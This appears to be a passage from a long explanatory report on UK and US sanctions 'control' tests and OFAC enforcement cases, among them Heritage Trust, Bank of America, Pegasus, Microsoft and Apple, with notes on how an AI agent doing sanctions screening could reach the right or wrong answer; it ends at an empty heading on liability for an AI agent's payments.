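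The remark also had little evidence behind it. The banks had conceded that Putin or Nabiullina had control if political control counted, so nobody tested how far either official's power over a particular company went. The Supreme Court gave permission to appeal in January 2024, but HM Treasury's account of the case law two years later mentions no ruling from the court.

### Litasco: influence that already exists

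Forty days after the appeal judgment, Mr Justice Foxton took a narrower view of control in the High Court case *Litasco SA v Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa SA* (2023). Litasco, a Swiss oil trader wholly owned by the Russian company Lukoil, had sold 950,000 barrels of Nigerian crude to Der Mond, a Senegalese trader. Der Mond paid only part of the price and at one point owed more than €44 million. Litasco asked for summary judgment, which a court gives without a trial when the other side has no realistic defence.

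Der Mond argued, among other defences, that sanctions prevented it from paying. It suggested that Lukoil's founder, Vagit Alekperov, might control Litasco. Alekperov had stepped down in April 2022, after Britain sanctioned him, and according to the evidence he held 8.5 percent of Lukoil. Foxton called the suggestion "pure speculation".

Der Mond also argued that Putin controlled Litasco. Foxton was willing to assume that Putin could take over the company whenever he liked, and that nothing in Russian law or practice would stop him. He still rejected the defence, because he read the regulation as covering "existing influence" over the company, not a situation that a listed person could bring about. On any other reading, he said, Putin would arguably control companies "of whose existence he was wholly ignorant".

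Foxton gave several reasons for distinguishing Mints. National Bank Trust belonged to an organ of the Russian state, while Lukoil was not state-owned. The appeal judges had endorsed "calls the shots" and not the family's wider version, "or can call the shots". The wording of the control test came from broadcasting law, where Parliament had used it to cover people who in practice ran a licensed broadcaster through clever arrangements. Finally, the rule in dispute was about making funds available to a listed person, so the test depended on whether Putin would decide how Litasco used the money, which Foxton thought "wholly improbable".

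This result is sensible but hard to reconcile with the text, because the words "would (if P chose to) be able" seem to describe a power that someone has not yet used.

### Hellard: what "if P chose to" means

In July 2024, Deputy Judge Nicholas Thompsell tried to reconcile the two decisions. The bankruptcy trustees of Anatoly Motylev, a Russian living in London, had received claims of £741 million, 53 percent of them from four failed Russian banks. A Russian state agency was liquidating the banks, and Nabiullina chaired its supervisory board. The trustees risked prosecution and fines if they wrongly treated the banks as free of sanctions, and a lawsuit from the banks if they wrongly shut them out.

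The trustees hired a corporate intelligence firm and gave OFSI everything they found. OFSI replied that it could not say whether a listed person controlled the agency. It also declined to attend the hearing, citing limited resources, and asked the trustees to remove it from the case.

The High Court divided control into four types:

| Type | Meaning | How to show it |
|---|---|---|
| De jure | A legal right to control the company now | Read the company's constitution and related documents |
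| Actual present de facto | The person runs the company without a legal right to | Find occasions when he decided what happened |
| Potential future de jure | A legal means of gaining control, such as an option to buy most of the shares | Read the agreement |
| Potential future de facto | The person could take control without any legal right but has not done so | Find some specific feature that would let him. The judge expected this to be very rare |

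Thompsell explained the last type by reading "if P chose to" strictly, so that the person's choice alone must be enough. A billionaire does not control every listed company he could afford to buy, because the shareholders might refuse to sell. Someone with a gun does not control a convenience store just because he could rob it, since he would face punishment. The Court of Appeal had criticised Cockerill for putting an "impermissible gloss" on the regulation. Thompsell admitted he was adding a gloss too, but considered his necessary.

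His reading handles the billionaire well, but it works badly when a listed man gives his shares to a cousin who will do whatever he asks. The listed man still needs the cousin's cooperation to get his way, so on the strictest version of the test he might not control the company until he gives his first order. Yet HM Treasury says proxies of this sort are among the arrangements the test exists to catch.

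On the facts, the High Court found nothing that gave the trustees reasonable cause to suspect control. But Thompsell said he could not rule definitively on whether control existed without more evidence about Russian law and government practice. His finding addresses the criminal test but does not settle strict civil liability, which depends on whether control existed.

### Refusing a deal because control is uncertain

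The Court of Appeal's *Tonzip Maritime (Singapore) PTE Ltd v 2 Rivers PTE Ltd* (2026) concerns tanker owners who were unsure who controlled Neftisa, a Russian company, and refused in November 2021 to load oil from it onto the *Catalan Sea*. The EU and UK had sanctioned Mikhail Gutseriev that year over his links to the Belarusian government, and he had reportedly passed Neftisa to his brother and kept 7 percent.

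The owners' screening service still described Neftisa as "associated to sanctioned individual". Its report linked to a newspaper article about the transfer, but the owners did not open the article. The charterers, who had hired the ship, sent opinions from two law firms that found no sign of control or thought it unlikely. Both firms relied on information supplied to them, and one expressly assumed the point in doubt, that the brother acted independently.

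The contract let the owners refuse an order that in their "reasonable judgment" would expose them to sanctions. The trial judge ruled against them in 2025 because they had no evidence that Gutseriev still controlled Neftisa. Shirley and Griffiths, in *The Catalan Sea sanctions clauses and evidence of control*, read his decision as a sign that courts would examine such evidence critically. The appeal court reversed the decision in May 2026, and Foxton, who had by then been promoted to that court, gave the leading judgment. Squire Patton Boggs' *The “real risk” threshold for sanctions exposure* explains that the owners needed only a reasonable judgment that there was a real risk, not proof of control. The ruling interprets a contract and does not change regulation 7, so a firm without such a clause can't simply rely on it.

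### Guidance and reform

The Foreign Office and OFSI published new guidance two days after the Litasco judgment. It does not bind courts, but the High Court later quoted it at length. Under the guidance, the government does not presume that a listed official controls a private company just because it is based in his country, and it does not consider that Putin controls the whole Russian economy merely because he is president. Nor does it generally treat a listed official as controlling the public body he or she leads. This last position is in some tension with the appeal judges' view of Nabiullina and the central bank's subsidiary.

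In May 2025 the government promised more clarity on the control test, and in February 2026 HM Treasury asked firms for evidence about it but proposed no reform. The Treasury maintained that a listed person can have control without ever having used it. In its example, a man gives his shares to three associates but keeps a deed that lets him replace most of the directors at any time. This is a poor example because a right to replace most of the board already appears to meet the first condition. The Treasury's document also swaps the definitions of Thompsell's two "potential future" types, so an AI agent relying on this official source would learn them backwards.

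OFSI received 42 responses to its call for evidence. According to its bulletin *Ownership and control*, firms most often met the problem of control that someone holds but does not use in Russian cases and with state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts. They disagreed about how to fix it. The bulletin left the test unchanged and under review. A&O Shearman's *UK OFSI and HMT publish insights from call for evidence* (2026) dates the bulletin to 30 June 2026.

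The EU test combines features of the American and British ones. Like OFAC, the EU sets the ownership threshold at 50 percent or more and adds together the stakes of listed persons, according to HM Treasury. Like Britain, it also freezes assets that a listed person controls, with authorities judging control case by case. The lawyers in one of the Neftisa opinions warned that EU authorities might view the facts differently and find that Gutseriev controlled his brother's votes.

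### Marking a screening system on control

The next table applies the competing British readings to National Bank Trust and to an invented private bakery chain in Kazan with no ties to the state.

| Who read the test | Does Putin control the bakery? | Does Putin or Nabiullina control National Bank Trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Cockerill, 2023 | No | No |
| Court of Appeal, October 2023 | Possibly | Yes |
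| Foxton, November 2023 | No | Probably |
| Government guidance, November 2023 | No, without specific evidence | Probably not, without specific evidence |
| Thompsell, 2024 | No | Probably |

All of these readers read the same words, and the judges had also heard argument from specialist barristers. The Court of Appeal even described the wording as clear. Two careful people can disagree about control on the same facts without either having made a mistake, whereas if they calculate different ownership totals from the same shareholdings, at least one of them is wrong.

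Testing a screening system on control cases with a fixed answer key therefore means choosing one judge's reading, and the key may go out of date. An answer of "not controlled" for National Bank Trust would have matched Cockerill's ruling until 6 October 2023, but contradicted the appeal judges from then on. It makes more sense to mark the system on whether it found the relevant facts, such as a deed or a recent transfer to a brother, and whether it recognised that the answer depended on a disputed reading. Easy cases can still be marked right or wrong, since none of these judges would clear a company whose directors take orders from a listed man.

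## Heritage Trust: three penalties after lawyers applied the 50 Percent Rule

OFAC has no general control test like Britain's, but in 2025 it took action against two investment firms and an attorney for handling family money that came from a sanctioned Russian oligarch. Lawyers had told all three that the money was not blocked.

### The trust and the nephew

Suleiman Kerimov made a fortune in energy and banking after the Soviet Union collapsed and has sat in the upper house of Russia's parliament since 2008, according to *Venture capital firm hit with $216 million penalty for ‘egregious’ violations* (2025) by ICIJ, an international group of investigative journalists. In July 2017, Citigroup set up Heritage Trust in Delaware with money from him, according to Bloomberg's *Citi Oversaw $1 Billion for Trust US Tied to Sanctioned Oligarch* (2025). The trust owned Definition Services, a British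 Virgin Islands company, which owned Prosperity Investments, a Guernsey partnership. Definition Services and Prosperity Investments both held stakes in American investments.

OFAC put Kerimov on the SDN List on 6 April 2018 because he was a Russian government official. He did not formally own Definition or Prosperity, so on paper he had no interest in the American investments that could be frozen.

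American investors dealt instead with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, who lived in Switzerland. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Russian Military Supply Chain, Kremlin-linked Networks, and Elites* (2022) calls him a primary financial facilitator for Kerimov. But OFAC did not list Gadzhiev until 14 November 2022, after all the dealings in these cases had ended, so a firm that screened his name at the time would have found no match.

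On 23 June 2022, OFAC notified Heritage Trust, which held about $1.3 billion, that its property was blocked. OFAC says it acted just before the trust moved everything out of the United States.

Kuncha Kerimova, who formally created the trust, disputes this account in a lawsuit. She says she set it up to share her own wealth with her descendants and that Kerimov had no influence over it. She also says the planned move abroad relied on a temporary US licence for winding down such trusts, according to Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Wrongly Accused US Trust of Aiding Sanctioned Russian Oligarch, Lawsuit Says* (2025). She argues that she has no clear way to challenge the freeze, because OFAC's procedure for leaving the SDN List does not explain how to unblock a trust that was never on it.

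### GVA Capital knew whose money it was

In 2016, GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, was raising money for an American company that ICIJ identifies as Luminar, which makes sensors for self-driving cars. GVA's senior managers visited Kerimov's estate in France at least twice and showed him prototypes. After he agreed to invest, they settled on $20 million with Gadzhiev, who passed on guidance from "the Investor". OFAC (2025) found that GVA understood "the Investor" to mean Kerimov.

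After the listing, GVA asked for a legal opinion, which concluded on 15 May 2018 that Prosperity was not blocked, because no listed person nominally owned half of it. OFAC says this was wrong. But the opinion also warned GVA that no sale or transfer of the shares could involve Kerimov, directly or indirectly.

GVA went on to make or attempt four deals:

| Deal | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018: transfer of Prosperity's stake to Definition | $18.5 million | Completed, with the trust as ultimate owner before and after |
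| June 2019: sale of the stake | $20 million | The trust's American fiduciary did not go ahead |
| August 2020: sale of this stake and two others | $50 million | Appears to have failed |
| April and May 2021: distribution of the shares | At least $18.5 million | Stalled in a dispute until OFAC froze the trust's property |

The fiduciary, someone who manages property on behalf of others, had to approve any sale. But in 2019, GVA sent the terms to Gadzhiev for his reaction before officially proposing them to the fiduciary.

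The four values total $107 million. OFAC imposed the statutory maximum of twice that amount, $214 million, for these dealings. Of that penalty, $177 million was for the three attempts that were never completed. An agent that prepares a forbidden transfer can therefore expose its firm to a penalty even if someone else stops the transfer.

The remaining $1,988,868 was for GVA's incomplete response to a subpoena. In 2021, GVA handed over about 173 documents and certified that it had finished. After OFAC warned it of a penalty in 2023, GVA produced about 1,300 more. OFAC counted 28 months of non-compliance as 28 violations, at $71,031 each.

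The total of $215,988,868 was the statutory maximum and the largest penalty OFAC had ever imposed on a non-bank financial firm, according to King & Spalding's *Recent OFAC and DOJ Activity Signals Potential New Era of Control-Based Sanctions* (2025). OFAC imposed it by notice, without a settlement. GVA's founders did not respond to ICIJ's requests for comment.

### What IPI did not tell its lawyers

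IPI Partners, the Chicago private equity firm whose penalty calculation appears earlier, did far more checking and had much the same history with Kerimov.

In January 2017, a senior member of IPI's investment committee met a former banker who represented Kerimov. That August, the banker introduced the member to Gadzhiev, Kerimov's nephew and representative. Definition committed $25 million to IPI's data centre fund in September. In November, the member spent an afternoon with Kerimov at his estate in Nice. Definition committed another $25 million on 29 March 2018, eight days before OFAC listed Kerimov.

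IPI then asked outside sanctions lawyers whether it had to block Definition's account. They read the trust's governance papers, which identified Kerimov as the initial source of the money but gave him no role in the trust or Definition. Because he did not formally own half of Definition, they concluded that IPI did not have to block the account. They also told IPI that it did not need to look further into where the money came from.

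IPI screened the other people and companies named in the documents and found no matches. A Definition representative confirmed in writing that Kerimov was "not affiliated" with the company or its owners. Definition also attested that none of the money came, directly or indirectly, from anyone under US sanctions.

But OFAC found that IPI had left out the most important facts when it asked for advice. It had not told the lawyers that the banker had been introduced as Kerimov's "gatekeeper", that the banker and Gadzhiev both represented him, or that the senior member had secured the money by meeting Gadzhiev and Kerimov in person. IPI kept dealing with Gadzhiev and his staff for four years. The 51 dealings were 18 requests for capital, 20 payments of profits and 13 management fees.

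To rely on the lawyers' advice in the investigation, IPI had to waive legal privilege, its right to keep that advice confidential. This let OFAC see the advice and the facts the lawyers had based it on.

### A trustee with several legal opinions

The third case is harder. OFAC (2025) settled with an attorney and former US government official who had agreed to act as fiduciary of an oligarch's family trust before OFAC listed the oligarch. The attorney, here called the trustee, could choose investments, appoint or remove other fiduciaries, and decide whether beneficiaries received money.

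OFAC does not name the trustee, the oligarch or the trust. But it added the oligarch to the SDN List on the same day as Kerimov, and the oligarch, like Kerimov, used a relative as his representative. The law firm Davis Polk treats all three enforcement cases as involving the same trust.

After the listing, the trustee consulted several law firms and hired one with sanctions experience to investigate. The firm concluded, from the information it had, that the trust did not appear to be blocked. The trustee stayed on until mid-2022, approving payments, asset transfers and agreements that OFAC counted as 122 apparent violations.

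OFAC believes the opinion rested partly on the understanding that the relative, whom it calls "the Proxy", had no real part in running the trust. The Proxy held no formal post but continued to be involved. OFAC says the trustee knew the oligarch and his circle well enough that the trustee should have realised the oligarch was still making decisions through the Proxy. It doesn't accuse the trustee of hiding anything from the lawyers.

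| | GVA Capital | IPI Partners | The trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Kerimov had approved the investment and Gadzhiev spoke for him | Kerimov was the source of the money, and a senior member had met him and his representatives | The oligarch had funded almost all of the trust, and the trustee knew his circle |
| Checks made | OFAC describes none apart from the legal opinion | Name screening, a written denial and an attestation | An investigation by outside lawyers |
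| Legal advice | Prosperity was not blocked, but no sale or transfer could involve Kerimov | No need to block the account or look further into the money | The trust did not appear to be blocked |
| Facts the lawyers lacked | OFAC does not say | The meetings and the representatives' roles | Probably the Proxy's real role |
| OFAC's finding | Egregious, because GVA acted willfully | Not egregious, but IPI had reason to know | Not egregious, but the trustee should have known |
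| Base penalty | $215,988,868 | $14,356,690 | $6,245,136 |
| Outcome | Full penalty imposed | Settled for $11,485,352 | Settled for $1,092,000 |

The trustee paid about 83 percent less than the base penalty. The usual discounts for a clean record and cooperation would together take off at most about 65 percent, and OFAC does not explain the rest of the reduction.

Legal advice seems to have helped the clients surprisingly little. OFAC lists four mitigating factors across the two settlements, and reliance on lawyers is not among them. OFAC mentions the advice under the aggravating factors, each time saying that the client had reason to know better. The advice may still have helped IPI and the trustee avoid a finding of egregious conduct.

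GVA received the most useful advice of the three but suffered the worst outcome, because it ignored its lawyers' warning. IPI's lawyers gave it an answer without warnings, and it still paid more than $11 million. A firm tempted by GVA's case to ask its lawyers a narrow question, in the hope of avoiding warnings, could therefore still be penalized.

OFAC says the trustee's continued service gave the trust "an air of legitimacy" and led other Americans to believe they could keep working for it. A large bank administered the trust, an experienced attorney served it, and well-known investors took its money. Someone checking the trust might have counted these as separate signs that it was safe, but each party may have been relying partly on the others.

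### The advisory on sham transactions

On 31 March 2026, OFAC issued general advice based on these cases. Its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) defines a sham transaction as one in which a blocked person gives up property on paper but keeps an interest in it. In one example, an oligarch put his private jet into a trust for his wife and kept flying in it.

OFAC lists seven red flags. The table compares each with what is known about Heritage Trust and shows whether someone with only the formal documents could have seen it.

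| Red flag | Heritage Trust | Visible in the formal documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms that are not commercially reasonable | OFAC does not describe the terms on which Kerimov's money went into the trust | Unclear |
| A transfer to family or close associates | It was a family trust | Yes |
| No clear purpose for the transfer | OFAC says it held Kerimov's assets, while Kerimova says it was for her descendants | Only the stated purpose |
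| Needless complexity involving higher-risk places | A Delaware trust owned a British Virgin Islands company, which owned a Guernsey partnership | Yes, though not whether the complexity was needless |
| A blocked person's continued involvement | OFAC says he acted through representatives | No |
| A transfer close to the listing | The trust was nine months old when OFAC listed Kerimov | Yes, but the timing is weak evidence |
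| Evasive answers about the blocked person | IPI received a clear written denial | The denial looked reassuring |

OFAC says that no factor, "alone or in combination with others", is decisive, and tells firms to consider the totality of the circumstances. Even all seven flags together would therefore not prove a sham. The flags that appear in the documents are common in honest family trusts, so these cases depend mostly on evidence that the blocked person stayed involved.

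In the advisory's footnotes, OFAC says the document "supplements the 50 Percent Rule" but lacks the force of law and does not change anyone's legal obligations.

### Has OFAC given up its clear rule?

Davis Polk thinks OFAC has weakened the rule without admitting it. Lawyers had long treated the 50 percent threshold as a bright line, and FAQ 402's older warning about sham sales seemed to concern people who secretly kept their shares. Davis Polk argues that OFAC now treats influence over an entity, or a possible benefit from it, as enough for sanctions to apply, and that firms cannot tell how far this exception extends.

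It also criticises OFAC for not showing how to resolve a red flag in a transaction's favour. Genuine sales often happen around the time of a sanctions listing because the owner wants to exit the investment, and rich people commonly put money in trust for relatives.

Davis Polk is slightly unfair about this, because OFAC does say that a sale between unrelated parties, at fair market value and in a competitive market, would tend to show that a transfer was genuine. But that guidance is little help with a family trust, which usually involves relatives and no sale.

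The case of Vladimir Potanin, another Russian oligarch, supports the complaint. He transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each for one of his young children. Before OFAC listed the company and the foundations in June 2024, it had already decided that he kept an interest in them and had stopped their money from passing through American banks. A bank that relied only on lists and ownership percentages could not have known this.

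OFAC's defenders would answer that the 50 Percent Rule was never the only test. In the prosecution of Vladislav Osipov, accused of helping the sanctioned oligarch Viktor Vekselberg keep using the yacht Tango, the Justice Department has argued that the rule is not a "safe harbor". According to King & Spalding, Osipov argued that the yacht became unblocked once Vekselberg's share of its holding company fell below half. Prosecutors replied that this reading would let any sanctioned person escape the law by using a company in which he owned slightly less than 50 percent. Freshfields' *OFAC Focuses on “Sham Transactions,” Warns Companies to Examine Ownership Structures* (2026) also says the rule is not a safe harbor and notes that OFAC had already warned of sham sales in FAQ 402.

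WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* offers the most convincing reading, which lies between these two. It suggests that OFAC could reconcile the advisory with the rule by saying that a blocked person can have an interest in property without owning shares. The 50 Percent Rule and a retained interest would then be two ways to show that property is blocked. This reading fits Heritage Trust well, because a trust has no shares to count. But OFAC applies the advisory to companies too, so its approach may spread beyond trusts, as Davis Polk fears.

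The first of OFAC's two reassurances is that it "does not seek to disturb legitimate dealings performed in good-faith compliance", but the same sentence limits this to property in which no blocked interest exists. Good faith therefore protects a firm only if it was right that no blocked interest existed, in which case it did not need protection. The trustee hired lawyers to investigate and followed their advice, yet still paid more than $1 million.

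The second reassurance is more useful. OFAC says firms can apply the red flags where information suggests that a blocked person had a "prior, documented interest" in the property, so a firm that buys pumps from an ordinary family company in Dubai does not have to treat every trust or relative as suspicious. All three cases easily meet the condition, since GVA had negotiated with Kerimov, IPI's papers identified him as the source of the money, and the oligarch had funded almost all of the trustee's trust. However, the guidance only covers when to look for red flags and does not excuse firms that miss a blocked owner who does not appear in their records.

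Davis Polk's criticism is weakest for GVA, whose lawyers had warned it against the conduct OFAC punished. It is somewhat stronger for IPI, whose lawyers gave incomplete advice, though IPI had withheld important facts from them. It is strongest for the trustee, who OFAC agrees relied on an investigation by experienced counsel. But OFAC relies on the continued involvement of the oligarch's relative, which the trustee was well placed to notice.

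None of them had the 2026 advisory to guide them between 2018 and 2022. WilmerHale notes that the advisory may help OFAC show in future cases that firms had fair notice. But OFAC had already warned in 2014 that companies controlled by blocked persons might face "future designation or enforcement action". A careful lawyer in 2018 could reasonably have read that as a warning about the future and concluded that the company was not yet blocked.

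OFAC was also slow to recognise Kerimov's interest in the trust. It learned of the planned share transfer in April 2021, three years after listing him, and took another 14 months to freeze the trust's property. It expected the firms to recognise his interest before it did. That expectation had some basis, because GVA and IPI had met Kerimov and knew who represented him.

### What an agent would have concluded

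Suppose that in April 2018 IPI had given an AI agent the trust papers and Definition's subscription agreements and written assurances, and asked it whether to block the account. The agent screens every name except Kerimov's and finds no match. It then finds that no listed person owns any of Definition's shares and concludes, as the lawyers did, that the account is not blocked.

A better agent could have found a reason for doubt in the same folder. The trust papers identified Kerimov as the initial source of the money, while Definition attested that none of it came from a sanctioned person. Both can be true if the attestation excludes money he gave before OFAC listed him, but it covers money "directly or indirectly derived from" such a person, so the agent should have asked whether it did. The agent should also have noticed that a trust stood at the top of the chain, where the percentage calculation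 is no longer informative, and answered "unknown" if it had only these documents.

Kerimov still influenced the investment through a representative after his listing, and that fact would have changed the answer to "blocked". GVA's evidence of this included messages in which Gadzhiev spoke for "the Investor" and received sale terms before the fiduciary did. IPI's evidence was its senior member's meetings and the firm's continued contact with Gadzhiev. The trustee could have recognised Kerimov's influence from years of working with him and his family.

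The trust agreement might have contained another decisive fact, whether Kerimov could receive the trust's money, but accounts of it conflict. TURBOFAC, a sanctions research service, quotes Bloomberg as reporting that Kerimov's mother, as grantor, could give the money to any descendant the agreement did not explicitly bar, and TURBOFAC adds that Kerimov was not barred. If so, an agent reading the agreement could have identified him as a possible beneficiary, and that contingent interest might be enough to block the property. But Kerimova alleges in her lawsuit that the agreement named him as a "Prohibited person" who could receive nothing, according to Export Compliance Daily. If she is right, the agreement would have made the trust look safer than OFAC believes it was.

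An agent with access to the firm's email and calendars might therefore do better than an outside lawyer who sees only what the client sends. Denying it those records would not protect the firm, because what senior managers know can count as the firm's knowledge. OFAC says advice must rest on "a complete picture of all material information available from across an organization". That standard would be hard to meet for an agent that sees only the compliance folder.

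Even full access to the records might not be enough, since a calendar entry for an afternoon in Nice may not mention Kerimov. The agent would have to ask the people who brought in the investor whether they had ever met him, who introduced them, and who now gives instructions about the money. It should keep asking the last question, because IPI reached its conclusion soon after the listing and then sent or received money 51 times while its staff continued to deal with Gadzhiev.

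## Bank of America and other penalties for failed screening

Heritage Trust's formal records showed no blocked owner, so ordinary screening had little to find. By contrast, OFAC's settlement with Bank of America on 13 October 2026 mostly concerned banks and people that OFAC had already blocked. The bank released some of the payments even though its software had flagged them.

Bank of America agreed to pay $11,662,930 for 475 apparent violations between September 2021 and April 2025, according to Mr. Sanctions' blog post *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026). OFAC calls the violations "apparent" because a settlement ends the case without a final finding. The transactions were worth about $14.8 million and came from four separate problems.

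| Problem | Violations | Value | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments through blocked banks | 403 | $14,340,100 | February 2022 to March 2025 |
| Exact matches ranked too low | 31 | $56,258 | September 2021 to February 2024 |
| Out-of-date watchlists | 32 | $247,371 | May to June 2023, and 7 February 2025 |
| Mishandled business accounts | 9 | $190,209 | May 2023 to July 2024, and April 2025 |

### The money-laundering penalty announced the same day

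Most headlines gave a figure much larger than OFAC's settlement. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the main US money-laundering law, fined the bank $1.2 billion. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, imposed a $750 million penalty, which FinCEN credited against its own, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*. The total was therefore about $1.21 billion, less than 1 percent of which came from OFAC's settlement.

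The money-laundering case rested on different duties. A bank must run a programme to detect suspicious transactions and report those it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" are suspicious, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026). Bank of America admitted willfully violating these requirements, though reckless disregard is enough to count as willful in this setting. It failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to the Treasury announcement in *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions Penalties* (2026).

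The two sets of rules also require different actions. A bank generally has 30 days after detecting a suspicious transaction to report it, and can do so after the payment has gone through, but it must stop a payment to a blocked person before the money leaves. An agent that reported sanctions matches only after paying would break the law each time it paid a blocked person.

### A directory that included blocked banks

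A bank with no branch in the payee's country usually sends money through intermediaries, known as correspondent banks. In May 2021, Bank of America automated its choice of intermediaries for cross-border payments, using a "routing directory" of banks from an outside vendor. Employees still entered some routes by hand, and customers could name an intermediary. The bank screened each payment after its details were filled in.

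In March 2022, after OFAC blocked several Russian banks over the invasion of Ukraine, Bank of America learned that some of them were still in the directory. Its own software could therefore route a payment through a blocked bank even if neither the customer nor the payee was under sanctions, which left screening as the main safeguard.

Some payments got through because OFAC had just blocked the intermediary and the bank had not yet updated its filter. In other cases the filter raised an alert, but an analyst mistook it for a false positive and approved the payment.

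The third cause was an "alert suppression rule". Banks use such rules because the same innocent customer can set off the same alert every month. When an analyst clears an alert as a false positive, the software releases any later alert with exactly the same details. If the analyst was wrong, the software repeats the mistake on every later matching payment without human review.

After several temporary fixes, the bank began automatically removing blocked banks from the directory in January 2023. But the 403 payments continued until March 2025, so this evidently did not fix the problem completely. Some of the later payments may have used routes chosen by employees and customers, which cleaning the directory would not affect.

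The bank told OFAC more than once that it was investigating, but it ran only one narrow lookback, a search of past transactions for violations it had missed. Mr. Sanctions recounts that the bank did not find the full extent of the problem until OFAC sent a subpoena in January 2025, almost three years after the bank learned about the directory.

An AI agent that pays suppliers could have the same problem. If the Ohio importer's agent checked only Corvane and let the bank choose the payment route, the agent would never see the intermediaries.

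### The other three problems

The second problem affected the bank's screening of its own customers. The software detected matches but ranked the alerts as low or medium priority, even when a customer's name and date of birth both exactly matched those of a blocked person. Three listed people kept using their bank or credit card accounts. The bank corrected the ranking in February 2024, six months after identifying the problem.

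This kind of failure doesn't show up in a test that only checks whether the software finds a match. The time between the alert and the decision also matters, because the customer can keep spending until someone acts.

The third problem was outdated data. For five weeks in 2023, a vendor's error kept changes to the SDN List out of the bank's screening file. Another American bank later in the payment chain blocked one of the resulting payments, but Bank of America did not discover the vendor's error until about a month later. In February 2025, a fault in the bank's own systems stopped it from loading the previous day's additions, and it processed 26 payments that day for a newly listed ship management company.

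The last problem involved two sets of business accounts. In May 2023, an analyst wrongly dismissed an alert about a newly listed person. The alert showed that he owned a business, which was therefore also blocked, but its account stayed open. The bank screened the account again that September while moving to a new platform, but rescreening every customer produced more alerts than its staff could handle. Nobody recognised the blocked interest until about July 2024. By then the business had made six transactions totalling $340.

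In April 2025, the bank restricted two other business accounts because OFAC had listed someone authorised to sign for them. The owner, the listed person's adult child, asked to close the accounts and move the money to an unrestricted account. OFAC had recently served the owner with a blocking notification too. Anti-money-laundering staff misunderstood the restriction and approved the request, and a branch moved $189,869. The sanctions team blocked the new accounts before the owner could spend anything.

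People made those last two mistakes, and the first involved a backlog that the bank's software change had worsened. An AI agent could probably have cleared the backlog faster. It could also have approved the April transfer if it saw the owner's request but not the reason for the restriction.

### Why the bank got no discount

OFAC found the case non-egregious. The bank had voluntarily disclosed 62 of the 475 violations, so the base penalty was half the transaction value for those plus the schedule amount for each of the other 413. OFAC charged the full base penalty, with no credit for cooperation or the repairs. The bank had answered OFAC's questions slowly and in pieces, which delayed the investigation.

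The February 2025 watchlist failure shows how much early disclosure can reduce a penalty. The bank searched for the affected payments and reported them itself. The 26 payments totaled $146,543, and with disclosure the base penalty is half of that, or about $73,000. Without disclosure, it would have been $10,000 per payment, or $260,000, if every payment fell in the same band of the penalty schedule as the average payment of $5,636.

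Bank of America had faced a similar case in July 2014, when it agreed to pay $16,562,700, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 24, 2014* (2014). Viswanatha (2014) reported in *Bank of America to pay $16.6 million to resolve U.S. sanctions violations* that the case involved only about $91,000 in transactions for six listed drug traffickers, as well as late reports on accounts owned by four others. The bank had known about a weakness in its screening tool and took more than two years to fix it.

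The 2014 penalty was about 180 times the value of those transactions, while the 2026 penalty was about four fifths of the value. The value of the transactions is therefore a poor guide to the size of the penalty.

### Pegasus, Microsoft and Apple

Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, the freight forwarder that screened its Chinese supplier too late, has about a dozen employees. OFAC had listed the supplier, Youli Technology Development, in May 2023 for shipping pill presses to makers of counterfeit drugs. Youli then changed its name but kept its phone number and email address, both of which were on the SDN List.

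Pegasus's policy required staff to screen all of these details. An employee checked only the new name and found no match, although Pegasus had already sent instructions to the listed email address. Mr. Sanctions' *Pegasus Worldwide Logistics Settles with OFAC for $175,015* (2026) says even a basic internet search of the phone number or email would have revealed Youli. A program could easily have screened the phone number and email every time.

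The machine was a $5,950 sugar packet filler for a nutritional supplement company, and OFAC accepted that it had a legitimate purpose. US customs officers detained it in November 2023 and gave Pegasus a notice that named OFAC, but Pegasus did not investigate. In February 2024, Pegasus responded to a subpoena by certifying that it had no relevant information. Six of its ten apparent violations were for that incomplete response, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), so the screening failure accounts for only part of the penalty.

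Microsoft's case was closer to Corvane's. Eckert Seamans' *Microsoft Agrees to Pay Nearly $3M for Alleged OFAC Sanctions Violations* (2023) describes how the company sold or activated software licences and provided services for blocked parties and customers in sanctioned places between July 2012 and April 2019. Its screening missed unlisted companies owned by people on the SDN List. It also missed listed names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters, which many customers in Russia and China used. Better name matching would have caught those names, but identifying the unlisted companies required ownership data.

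Apple's mistake was much simpler. It paid a Slovenian app developer on the SDN List after its screening tool failed to match "SIS DOO", the name in Apple's system, with "SIS d.o.o.", the name on the list ("d.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd"). Apple's records also named the developer's owner, who was on the list too, as the account administrator, but Apple did not screen people in that role.

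Under the simple scoring rule used for Dmitri Veslenko, the two versions of the name score only 40 if the software counts capitals, spaces and full stops as characters, but 100 if it first removes the punctuation and ignores capitals. No sensible threshold would make up for skipping that step.

| Firm | Step that failed | How long it went on | Base penalty | Amount paid | What lowered the penalty |
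|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | Staff checked the name but not the phone number or email | Nearly five months before Pegasus recognised the supplier | $205,900 | $175,015 | Repairs to its controls and a promise of more reporting to OFAC |
| Microsoft | Screening left out companies that listed persons owned | Violations over almost seven years | $5,960,532 | $2,980,266 | Voluntary disclosure and significant repairs |
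| Apple | The tool did not standardise company names | About two years | $576,434 | $466,912 | Voluntary disclosure, cooperation and repairs |
| Bank of America | Routing, alert review, ranking and list updates | Almost three years before it found the full extent of the blocked-bank problem | $11,662,930 | $11,662,930 | Partial disclosure reduced the base, with no further discount |

Microsoft's disclosure reduced its base penalty, and OFAC then halved that amount, even though it found that the company had shown reckless disregard for sanctions. The statutory maximum was more than $404 million, according to WTTL's *Microsoft Settles with OFAC and BIS for Violations*. Microsoft also settled with BIS for $624,013 over related violations.

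What the four firms did after finding the fault made a large difference, and Bank of America handled that part worst.

### Who answers for an AI agent's payment

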